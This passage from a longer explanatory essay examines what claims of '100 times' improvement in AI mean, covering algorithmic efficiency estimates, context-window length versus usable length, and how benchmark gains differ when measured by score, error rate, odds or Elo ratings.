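All these rates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

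Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the standard kind of network before 2017, gives 21.7x, but the models that combined the innovations were only 7.9x more efficient.

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute in larger training runs. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When the researchers extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Another 3.7x came from the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Everything else added 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. For a run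 of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be as low as 20x.

The measured gain from a new method can grow with compute even if nobody changes the method. Suppose, for illustration, that performance depends on *C*^0.08 under an old method and on *C*^0.10 under a new one, where *C* is compute in units that make the two methods equal at *C* = 1. The old method then needs compute *C*^1.25 to match the new one with compute *C*, so the gain is *C*^0.25. Every time compute grows 10,000-fold, the gain grows tenfold.

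The yearly rate of improvement depends on the baseline method. Many recent models are Transformers with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training such models on ever larger budgets, the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. For the same models, the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, so the yearly rate is zero. Anyone claiming "100 times the effective compute" therefore has to specify the old method, the size of the run and the date.

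The evidence for the large figures is indirect. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 compute budget. The LSTM might also have done better with as much tuning as Transformers have had. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the multiplier could change considerably.

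### Better data or better algorithms

A gain of 10x a year would compound to a million-fold gain over six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the modest differences in design between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes such gains mainly to better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and often to text that other models wrote for training. However, Millidge thinks changes to the algorithms themselves have recently begun to matter more.

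Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this explanation. They chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer text was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12, and switching to the newer recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. Changing both was equivalent to only about 15x the compute (1.57x a year), much less than the 44x expected from multiplying the two gains.

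Experiments on small models probably overstate the role of data. Small models have little room for useless text, while large ones can absorb almost anything, so careful filtering may matter less at the frontier. Small runs also miss an important benefit of better recipes, because many changes to model design mainly stop very large training runs from breaking down and don't help runs that would have been stable anyway. The experiment also left out text written by other models, which may be one of the largest sources of improvement.

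The main estimates compare quite different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Time to a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Small language models at the same test score | 1.57x | 10 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Language models against an LSTM, at the compute typical of notable models each year | 2.1x | 6 years |
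| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a combined capability scale | 6x | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | The least compute that reaches a given capability level | 16x to 60x | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

### A sceptical account

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than 10x more efficient in total, or about 30 percent a year. He excludes the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He thinks Epoch AI's much higher figure of 3x a year mostly reflects those two changes paying off more as developers scaled up.

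Byrnes is also sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. He suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. For example, a company might use 60 percent of its chips' capacity, drop to 40 percent after buying many more chips because they are harder to coordinate, and then return to 60 percent through clever programming. If it counted the recovery as a 1.5x gain in algorithms and also counted all the new chips as extra compute, it would be counting the same improvement twice.

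Byrnes does what he calls a quick sanity check using nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of about 600x. He guesses that this breaks down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from using the hardware better and 8x from data. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9x a year.

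Some replies to his post are fairly strong. One commenter pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate and had not claimed 4x for all seven years. Another listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested. A member of the team replied that these came too late for a study that ends in 2023. A third commenter argued that Epoch's data include models trained with similar compute at different dates, so a good statistical method should find no progress if later models are no better than earlier ones. In principle this answers Byrnes's objection, but the commenter conceded that compute rises so closely with date in the data that the results are very noisy.

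Much of this dispute is about what counts as an algorithm. Byrnes agrees that a model trained today is far better than an old one trained with the same compute, and that better data explain part of the difference. His estimate is most useful to someone asking whether AI developers could make rapid progress with new ideas alone, but a company predicting what its next training run will achieve should count improvements in data too.

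### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, measures capability per parameter, a research counterpart to Musk's "intelligence density". *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes this density as the smallest number of parameters that would be enough for a model's performance, divided by the number the model has. If 10 billion parameters would be enough and the model has 20 billion, its density is 0.5. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

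A hundredfold improvement is 6.6 doublings, which would take about 22 months at this rate. A model with 5 billion parameters would then match one from 22 months earlier with 500 billion. This supports Musk's remark only if he meant smaller files. The Tsinghua group says nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so its density measure is only relative and based on common benchmarks.

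The trend also seems to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models could recall. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 points higher, so a model one hundredth the size would score about 30 points lower. Newer models show no clear sign of making up that difference.

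So if the trend continues for two years, a laptop model might do as well on reasoning tests as today's large models while storing far fewer facts. It could look up the missing facts if the test allows a search engine.

### What 100 times the effective compute buys

The simplest output to compare with training compute is loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute. The exponent usually quoted from that work is about 0.05, so 100 times the compute lowers the loss by about a fifth (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79).

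More recent studies report larger exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, and they cite others from 0.092 to 0.154. But they first subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. With an exponent of 0.093, 100 times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by about 35 percent. For a model with a loss of 3.0, the part above the floor falls from 1.1 to 0.72, so the total loss falls by 13 percent, to 2.62. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 5.0 to 7.3 percent.

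Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the model may become more than 13 percent more useful. A slightly better prediction may be the difference between a program that runs and one that crashes. Loss does show that 100x more compute need not produce a 100x improvement in anything else.

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues is closer to what people care about. With their average value of *k*, 100 times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale and the original GPT-4 scored 1.60, so a hundredfold increase covers about three quarters of that gap. If *k* is taken from each LLaMA family separately, the share ranges from about half to nine tenths. These estimates assume that the relationship in the LLaMA models also holds for much larger ones.

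### Greenblatt's exchange rate

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how gains in effective compute would increase the number, speed and quality of AI workers after AI systems match the best human researchers and take over AI research. He guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute from better software could bring 3 times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as moving from 2,000th best in a profession to 100th. Alternatively, he suggests, quality might rise by about 1.2 standard deviations. He describes the whole proposal as speculative.

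For two orders of magnitude, every step applies twice. There are 9 times as many copies, each running about 1.6 times as fast, so the AI does about 14 times as much work. The quality gain is either a 400-fold improvement in rank or a rise in ability of 2.4 standard deviations. These can have very different consequences, and the next table applies both to a profession of 2 million people whose abilities follow a normal distribution.

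| Rank before | Rank after a 400-fold improvement | Rank after a gain of 2.4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000th | 1,000th | About 1,200th |
| 40,000th | 100th | About 8th |
| 4,000th | 10th | Better than anyone: about the best in eight such professions |

The two rules nearly agree for an AI that starts out merely good, but they differ by a factor of almost 80 in rank for one that starts near the top. Greenblatt thinks rank may be the better guide around the level of the best humans, and standard deviations may be the better guide beyond it, where his estimates matter most and no human data exist.

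His evidence for 1.2 standard deviations is thin. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five exams, averaging 1.2, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. This implies 1.6 to 2.4 standard deviations for a hundredfold gain. Three successive reasoning models from OpenAI fit a similar rate. But he gets 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain from a program that plays the board game Go, and 2 to 6 from the link between brain size and IQ in humans. His comparisons therefore give a range of 1.6 to 12 standard deviations for a hundredfold gain. The lower figure would move a median professional into the top 6 percent, while the upper one is far beyond any human who has ever lived.

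The same gain in effective compute can let developers run different numbers of copies, depending on where the gain comes from. Greenblatt assumes better software on the same hardware, which can reduce the compute needed to run each copy. A developer could also get 100 times the effective compute by training with 100 times as much compute and the same methods. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run would produce a model with about 10 times the parameters, and each copy would need about 10 times as much compute to run. The same hardware would then support a tenth as many copies instead of nine times as many.

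Greenblatt also expects AI abilities to be uneven, far above human level on some tasks and lagging on others. In some fields, being much better than the best human may bring little extra benefit. A ranking within a profession hides both problems, because it treats the profession as one skill.

### Why the factor doesn't carry over to capability

Effective compute is an input, so a 100-fold increase in it doesn't imply that capability grows by any particular factor. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues assume, going from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP improves a model as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, although the second step requires 100 times as much additional compute. Their capability scale also has no true zero, so even a large gain on it can't be expressed as "times as capable".

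The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how large a factor of 100 is. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, before counting improvements made after pretraining. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 100 is between a third and two fifths of that increase. In the four years between the two models, language models went from writing barely coherent text to answering fluently on almost any subject. Most people would call the improvement from a factor of 100 big, but it would be hard to find a task on which it made the model exactly 100 times better.

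## Context length: how much text a model accepts and how much it can use

The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model accepts at once. The instructions, any documents and the conversation so far all have to fit inside it. Like bytes and dollars, tokens have a true zero, so anyone can check a claim of "a window 100 times as long" against the figures that developers publish. Finding out how much of that text a model can use is much harder.

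### From 2,000 tokens to a million

GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, or roughly 1,500 English words (Rickard, *The Context Length Observation*). A million tokens is about 490 times as much, or 750,000 words, which AI Toolbox (2026) compares to a 1,500-page book.

A million tokens is now the usual context length for leading developers' models. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of its latest models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving 128,000 for the answer. Google's *Gemini models* page gave an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, and AI Toolbox, which has no connection to Google, reports the same limit for Gemini 4.

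Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows grew about 30x a year from mid-2023 to June 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 10x to 50x. It collected 123 models, kept those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the lengths. At 30x a year, a hundredfold increase takes 16 months.

The leading companies' context windows have not grown that fast. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million tokens in May 2024. Thirtyfold yearly growth from there would have brought the limit to about 10 billion by November 2026, but most flagship models still accept about 1 million. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the window grew a little less than threefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about four and a half years.

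### What it means to use the text

Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still performs above a stated level on a stated task. To measure it, researchers set the same kind of problem in longer and longer inputs until the score drops below the pass mark. (This has little to do with how long a job would take a person, since someone could search a million tokens for one name in seconds.)

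In the classic test, called a needle in a haystack, the model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a mass of irrelevant text. *VTCBench* (2025) describes this as testing simple retrieval rather than understanding. The question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can succeed by matching them.

A benchmark called NoLiMa removes that shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know where the opera house is. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the design with a second hidden sentence, which contradicts common knowledge in one version. It also requires models to cite their evidence, which helps show whether they relied on the text or on what they already knew.

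Other tests require a model to tell similar passages apart or combine several facts. In MRCR, the model has to find one particular passage in a long conversation that also contains one, three or seven similar ones. RULER, a suite from 2024, added various kinds of needles and tasks that require combining scattered information. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's information-combining tasks because the best models had become too good at them for the scores to distinguish between those models.

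Tests can also ask about a whole document. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced a test in which people who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. The evidence can be spread over many chapters, so there may be no single sentence that settles which claim is true.

### How the task and the pass mark change the answer

For its 2025 results, Epoch AI used a pass mark of 80 percent and two tests, the easiest form of MRCR and a set of questions about stories. For each model and test, the researchers fitted a line showing how accuracy fell with the logarithm of the input length, then calculated the length at which the line crossed 80 percent. They averaged each model's two lengths, estimating the missing one if the model had taken only one test.

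| Model | Release | Window, in tokens | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 130,000 | 687 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

Meta's context window grew 77-fold between the two Llama models, while the usable length shrank by a third. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and o3 had a fifth of GPT-4.1's window but about 52 times its usable length.

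On the story questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to use almost its whole window, but on the version of MRCR with eight similar passages it scored above 80 percent only at 8,000 tokens. Its usable length therefore differed by a factor of about 110 between the two tests. The longer length is partly an extrapolation, because the story questions stopped at 192,000 tokens.

The pass mark can matter as much as the test. With Epoch's straight line, accuracy at length *L* is *a* − *b* log₁₀ *L*, where *b* is the number of percentage points lost each time the input becomes ten times as long. The usable length at a pass mark *q* is then

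*L* = 10^((*a* − *q*)/*b*)

Suppose a model scores 90 percent at 1,000 tokens, 80 percent at 10,000, and 70 percent at 100,000. Lowering the pass mark from 90 to 70 percent multiplies its usable length by 100 without any change to the model.

For the same reason, a modest gain in accuracy can greatly increase usable length. If a new version of this model scored 20 points higher at every length up to 1 million tokens where the old one scored below 80 percent, its length at the 80 percent mark would also grow 100-fold. This helps explain why Epoch found that usable length had grown more than 250-fold in nine months, much faster than the context window. Epoch's fitted rate was 3,000x per year, with an interval from 200x to 20,000x, and it cautioned that the rate was hard to estimate from so little data.

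### Newer models on long inputs

Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. They averaged each model's scores over the range of lengths, weighting each interval by its width in tokens. On the eight-passage form of MRCR, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 percent up to 128,000 tokens but 50 percent up to 1 million. This implies an average of about 45 percent between 128,000 and 1 million.

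But the same model averaged 98 percent over the whole range when it was given a large block of labelled examples and asked to sort new items into categories. If the pass mark is 80 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro can use far more text for sorting than for finding a passage.

The models' overall scores were 24 percent lower on average when the range extended to 1 million tokens. The smallest drop was 8.5 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6, and the largest was 60.5 percent, for a non-reasoning version of GLM-4.7. Some of the decline comes from limited context windows, because the researchers cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model to accept.

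The contrast between tasks is even sharper in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All five did nearly perfectly when they only had to recall a fact. Other tests required them to keep track of something that changes, such as the position of balls under cups as someone swaps the cups. Each step is easy and there is little to remember, but missing one swap can ruin the answer. On the cups, a similar game with piles of coins, and a simulated market, the models were often no better than simple strategies such as guessing, and sometimes worse.

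Those results come from 50 problems per task, which the models were told not to solve by writing code. Yen and colleagues imposed this rule because many real situations are too loosely structured for a program to handle. An agent that could write a short program to follow the swaps would probably do much better. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. In a separate experiment on reasoning models, results sometimes improved when the reasoning allowance rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, then levelled off.

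Long inputs seem to hurt performance even when the model finds the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models lost between 13.9 and 85 percent of their performance as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information and the input still fit within the advertised window. The difficulty of the questions matters too. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but their performance collapsed on the harder ones.

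The loss is smaller on ordinary questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4 to 12.4 percent.

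### What 100 times the text costs

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so *n* tokens require about *n*²/2 comparisons. Making a text 100 times longer, from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, therefore increases the number of comparisons 10,000 times, from about 500,000 to about 5 billion.

The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, so the total increase depends on attention's share of the computation at the shorter length. The total grows about 199-fold (99 + 100) if that share was 1 percent, and 1,090-fold if it was 10 percent.

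A long input also makes the model write its answer more slowly. The model stores numbers for each token it has read and uses them every time it writes a new token. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that memory use and the time per new token both grow with the length of the context. On leading open models, writing can cost as much as 7x more with a long context than with a short one. Customers rarely notice, because most prices per token are the same at any length. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Reading 900,000 tokens therefore costs $18, which is 200 times the 9 cents for reading 9,000.

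Several inventions have made long context windows practical. As Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2019 method called multi-query attention greatly reduced the memory that long inputs need, but made models somewhat worse. Later versions recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Another technique, YaRN, lets a model trained mostly on short texts handle long ones with much less training on long texts. Byrnes could not find a good estimate of these methods' benefit as a multiplier.

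None of them changes the number of comparisons in standard attention, but other designs do. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length. Both can miss details that turn out to matter, because sparse attention may skip them and linear attention may lose them from the summary.

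### A hundredfold window and a 5 percent gain

A hypothetical property firm asks a model 100 questions about its leases. Of these, 94 concern a single lease of about 4,000 tokens, five concern a building whose leases and amendments total 50,000 tokens, and one concerns the firm's whole archive of 900,000 tokens.

| | Old model | New model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window, in tokens | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
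| Usable length at 80% accuracy, in tokens | 8,000 | 64,000 | 8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 85 | 89 | 1.05 |

The old model gets 85 of the 94 single-lease questions right. It gets the other nine wrong because it misreads legal language, which the longer window doesn't fix. The new model also answers four of the five questions about the building. It accepts the whole archive but gets the question about it wrong, because 900,000 tokens is far beyond its usable length.

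For the manager of that one building, the same upgrade raises the score from zero to four out of five. That gain can't be expressed as a finite factor because the old score was zero. Similarly, a cost ratio can't be calculated for a task that the old model could never complete.

### When a longer window makes a task possible

A model with a short window can sometimes still work with a long text. Software can search the leases for the relevant pages and show the model only those. An agent can also use compaction, replacing its earlier work with a summary whenever the context fills up. *You don't need long context* found that frequent compaction reduced leading models' accuracy little or not at all on a broad range of tasks with long inputs or many steps, and questioned whether models need long windows at all.

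Search and summaries work best when someone can tell in advance which details will matter. That is hard when the task is to find two contradictory clauses hundreds of pages apart, because neither looks important by itself. It is also hard when a question about a novel depends on small hints in many chapters, or when a pattern shows up only across thousands of examples. A model with a short window could do such tasks only by luck or with a very good system of notes. A longer window may let a model do them in one pass, if it can use the extra text.

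Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* considers how a window of 10 billion tokens might let a model keep learning after release by holding new knowledge in context. This would address one of the main limits on how useful current systems are. Epoch adds that such a window would be prohibitively slow or expensive without a lot of progress in both hardware and algorithms. With standard attention, going from 1 million tokens to 10 billion would multiply the number of comparisons between tokens by 100 million.

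## Capability scores: percentages, odds and indices

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Suppose a new model raises the score from 90 to 99.9 percent. Its developer could correctly call this an 11 percent improvement, based on the score, or a hundredfold improvement, based on the error rate, which fell from 10 to 0.1 percent.

| | Old model | New model | Factor |
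|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 1,000 tasks | 900 | 999 | 1.11 |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 9 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 111 |

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If the success rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it grows by a factor of *p*₂/*p*₁ and the error rate shrinks by a factor of (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). The odds grow by the product of these two factors. If the success rate goes from 90% to 99.9%, for example, the odds grow by a factor of 1.11 × 100 = 111.

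At the low end of the scale, the first two factors are reversed. A model that improves from 0.1 to 10 percent gets 100 times as many answers right, but its errors fall only from 999 to 900 per 1,000, a factor of 1.11. The odds of a correct answer again rise by a factor of 111.

No score can exceed 100 percent, so a model that starts at 90 percent can't improve its score by more than a factor of 1.11. Only a model that starts at 1 percent or below can get 100 times as many answers right. The error rate can always fall by another factor of 100, but the benchmark needs enough tasks to measure the drop. With 200 tasks, one error is 0.5 percent, so a model that starts with a 10 percent error rate can show at most a 20-fold drop before it reaches zero errors. Mistakes in the answer key also limit the measured drop. If 1 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 99 percent,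 so the measured error rate falls only tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Lucky guesses distort low scores. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets about 25 percent. A rise from 30 to 60 percent doubles the score, but the margin above guessing grows sevenfold, from 5 points to 35. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which the small model Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8 percent on a test of yes-or-no questions by almost always answering "yes". It was right on at least 88 percent of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and at most 16 percent of those whose correct answer was "no".

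### Which factor matters to whom

The number of correct answers matters most when failures do little harm. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate could be transformative. If software can check proofs automatically, a model whose success rate rises from 0.1 to 10 percent finds 100 times as many proofs, and its failed attempts waste only computation.

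Errors matter more when someone has to find and fix each one, or when the system is used very many times. An error rate 0.3 percentage points higher means 3 million more errors in a billion queries.

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that works 99.9 percent of the time has three nines. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, so a hundredfold cut adds two nines. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares three nines with five and describes the difference in failures as an order of magnitude. The difference is two orders of magnitude, since a million tasks would produce 1,000 failures at three nines and 10 at five.

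As Kim and colleagues point out, estimating such rare failures precisely takes a prohibitive number of runs. If runs are independent, about 3,000 successes in a row give 95 percent confidence that a model has at least three nines of reliability. Five nines would take about 300,000.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses the "march of nines", AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for his observation that each further nine takes about as much engineering effort as the last. But the benefit of each nine can differ greatly. If a job needs 100 steps to succeed, each independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 0.003 percent of the time at 90 percent per step, 36.6 percent at 99 percent, and about 90 percent at 99.9 percent. The improvement in the first table, from 90 to 99.9 percent, multiplies the success rate of each step by 1.11 and that of the whole job by about 34,000.

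Measured error rates on ordinary work have fallen slowly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of how well AI did tasks from the labour market. At the main quality threshold, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so a hundredfold fall would take 15 to 18 years at that pace. When the work had to be of superior quality, the failure rate halved every 3.2 to 4.5 years, so a hundredfold fall would take 21 to 30 years. These halving times describe the middle of the fitted curves, so they are a weak guide to how quickly rare failures will disappear.

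Two systems with the same error rate can also differ a lot in usefulness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A firm can give the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it has to check everything the second one does. The paper therefore measures consistency, robustness to small changes, how well an agent's confidence matches its results, and how severe its failures are. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose faster.

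In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same work, the researchers say that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. They also show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of scale. Extending their reliability trend in a straight line would make agents 100 percent reliable in three years, a forecast they don't believe. A rising straight line on a percentage scale must eventually reach 100, but an error rate that falls tenfold every few years never reaches zero.

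An AI system's errors may fall a hundredfold on a benchmark but much less for a particular customer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) defines reliability as the probability of providing the required service without failure, in future use, under stated conditions. Testers who pick tasks to provoke failures learn what can go wrong, but they also need to know what a user will ask to learn how often it will go wrong for that user.

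### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

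In those 14 months, the best score rose about 20-fold. The error rate fell about 40-fold, from 95 percent to 2.4 percent. The odds of solving a problem rose about 770-fold, from 1:19 to about 41:1. The gain was therefore 1.3, 1.6 or 2.9 orders of magnitude, depending on whether it is measured by score, error rate or odds.

But the two scores come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 started with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the correction could have raised scores without any change in the models. To measure the improvement properly, someone would have to run the best model of July 2025 on the corrected set.

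A rough calculation suggests that the correction explains little of the rise. Suppose 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model got no credit for any of them. Its score on the sound problems would then have been about 9 percent, which would lower the score factor from 20 to 11 but hardly change the error factor.

The small number of problems is a bigger difficulty for the error and odds factors. On 43 problems, a 2.4 percent error rate is a single failure. One more failure would have halved both factors, to about 20 for errors and 390 for odds. With no failures, neither factor would have a finite value. According to QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

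### Elo points and the odds of winning

A contest can produce a real ratio scale of strength. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rate players by their results against one another. Similar ratings work for AI models when people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. If *A* and *B* are the ratings of two players, the first player's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

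The odds of winning are therefore 10^((*A* − *B*)/400). A 100-point lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. The odds depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. This means a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500.

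Elo is a logarithmic version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength *s* and sets the odds of one player beating another at *s*₁/*s*₂. Strength has a true zero, because a player with zero strength would lose to everyone else. A player who becomes 100 times as strong gains 800 Elo points, and their odds of beating any given opponent become 100 times as high.

| Chance of winning before | Chance after the odds rise 100-fold |
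|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

In terms of winning odds, "100 times stronger" has a definite meaning, but it describes only how often a player wins. Lewis gives the example of the best chess engines, which would never lose to a human however many games they played. Their odds of beating people are effectively infinite, but few would call them infinitely better at chess. They never lose partly because they never make a clear mistake, and avoiding mistakes is only one part of playing well.

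Draws complicate the ratio. As one reader pointed out to Lewis, the usual formula gives a chess player's chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournaments start their games from unbalanced positions instead. The gap between two engines' ratings can therefore depend on which starting positions the organisers choose.

The odds of winning also depend on how small a difference the judge can detect. In another of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. Employers who can detect a 1 percent difference will almost always hire Alice, while those who can only detect a 50 percent difference will choose almost at random. The ratio of winning odds could therefore be enormous or close to 1 without any change in either person's productivity.

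We can treat a benchmark as a contest in which each question is an opponent. A model that gets 50 percent right has odds of 1 to 1 and a model that gets 33 percent right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong on that benchmark. Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty requires a slightly more complex method.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of capability. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent, and the best models' scores often rise from one end to the other within months. Ho and colleagues, whose scale was used for one of the estimates of training efficiency, combined many benchmarks to compare models over a longer period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method and, according to Epoch AI, now combines 41 benchmarks.

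The method predicts each model's score on each benchmark from three numbers:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. *σ* is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. With a slope of 1, it rises to 73 percent when capability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units, and 95 percent at three. With a slope of 2, it reaches 88 percent at one unit. A benchmark tends to have a steep slope if its tasks are about equally hard.

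Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale. Suppose, for example, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and that the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

1. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73 percent, so its capability is 1.
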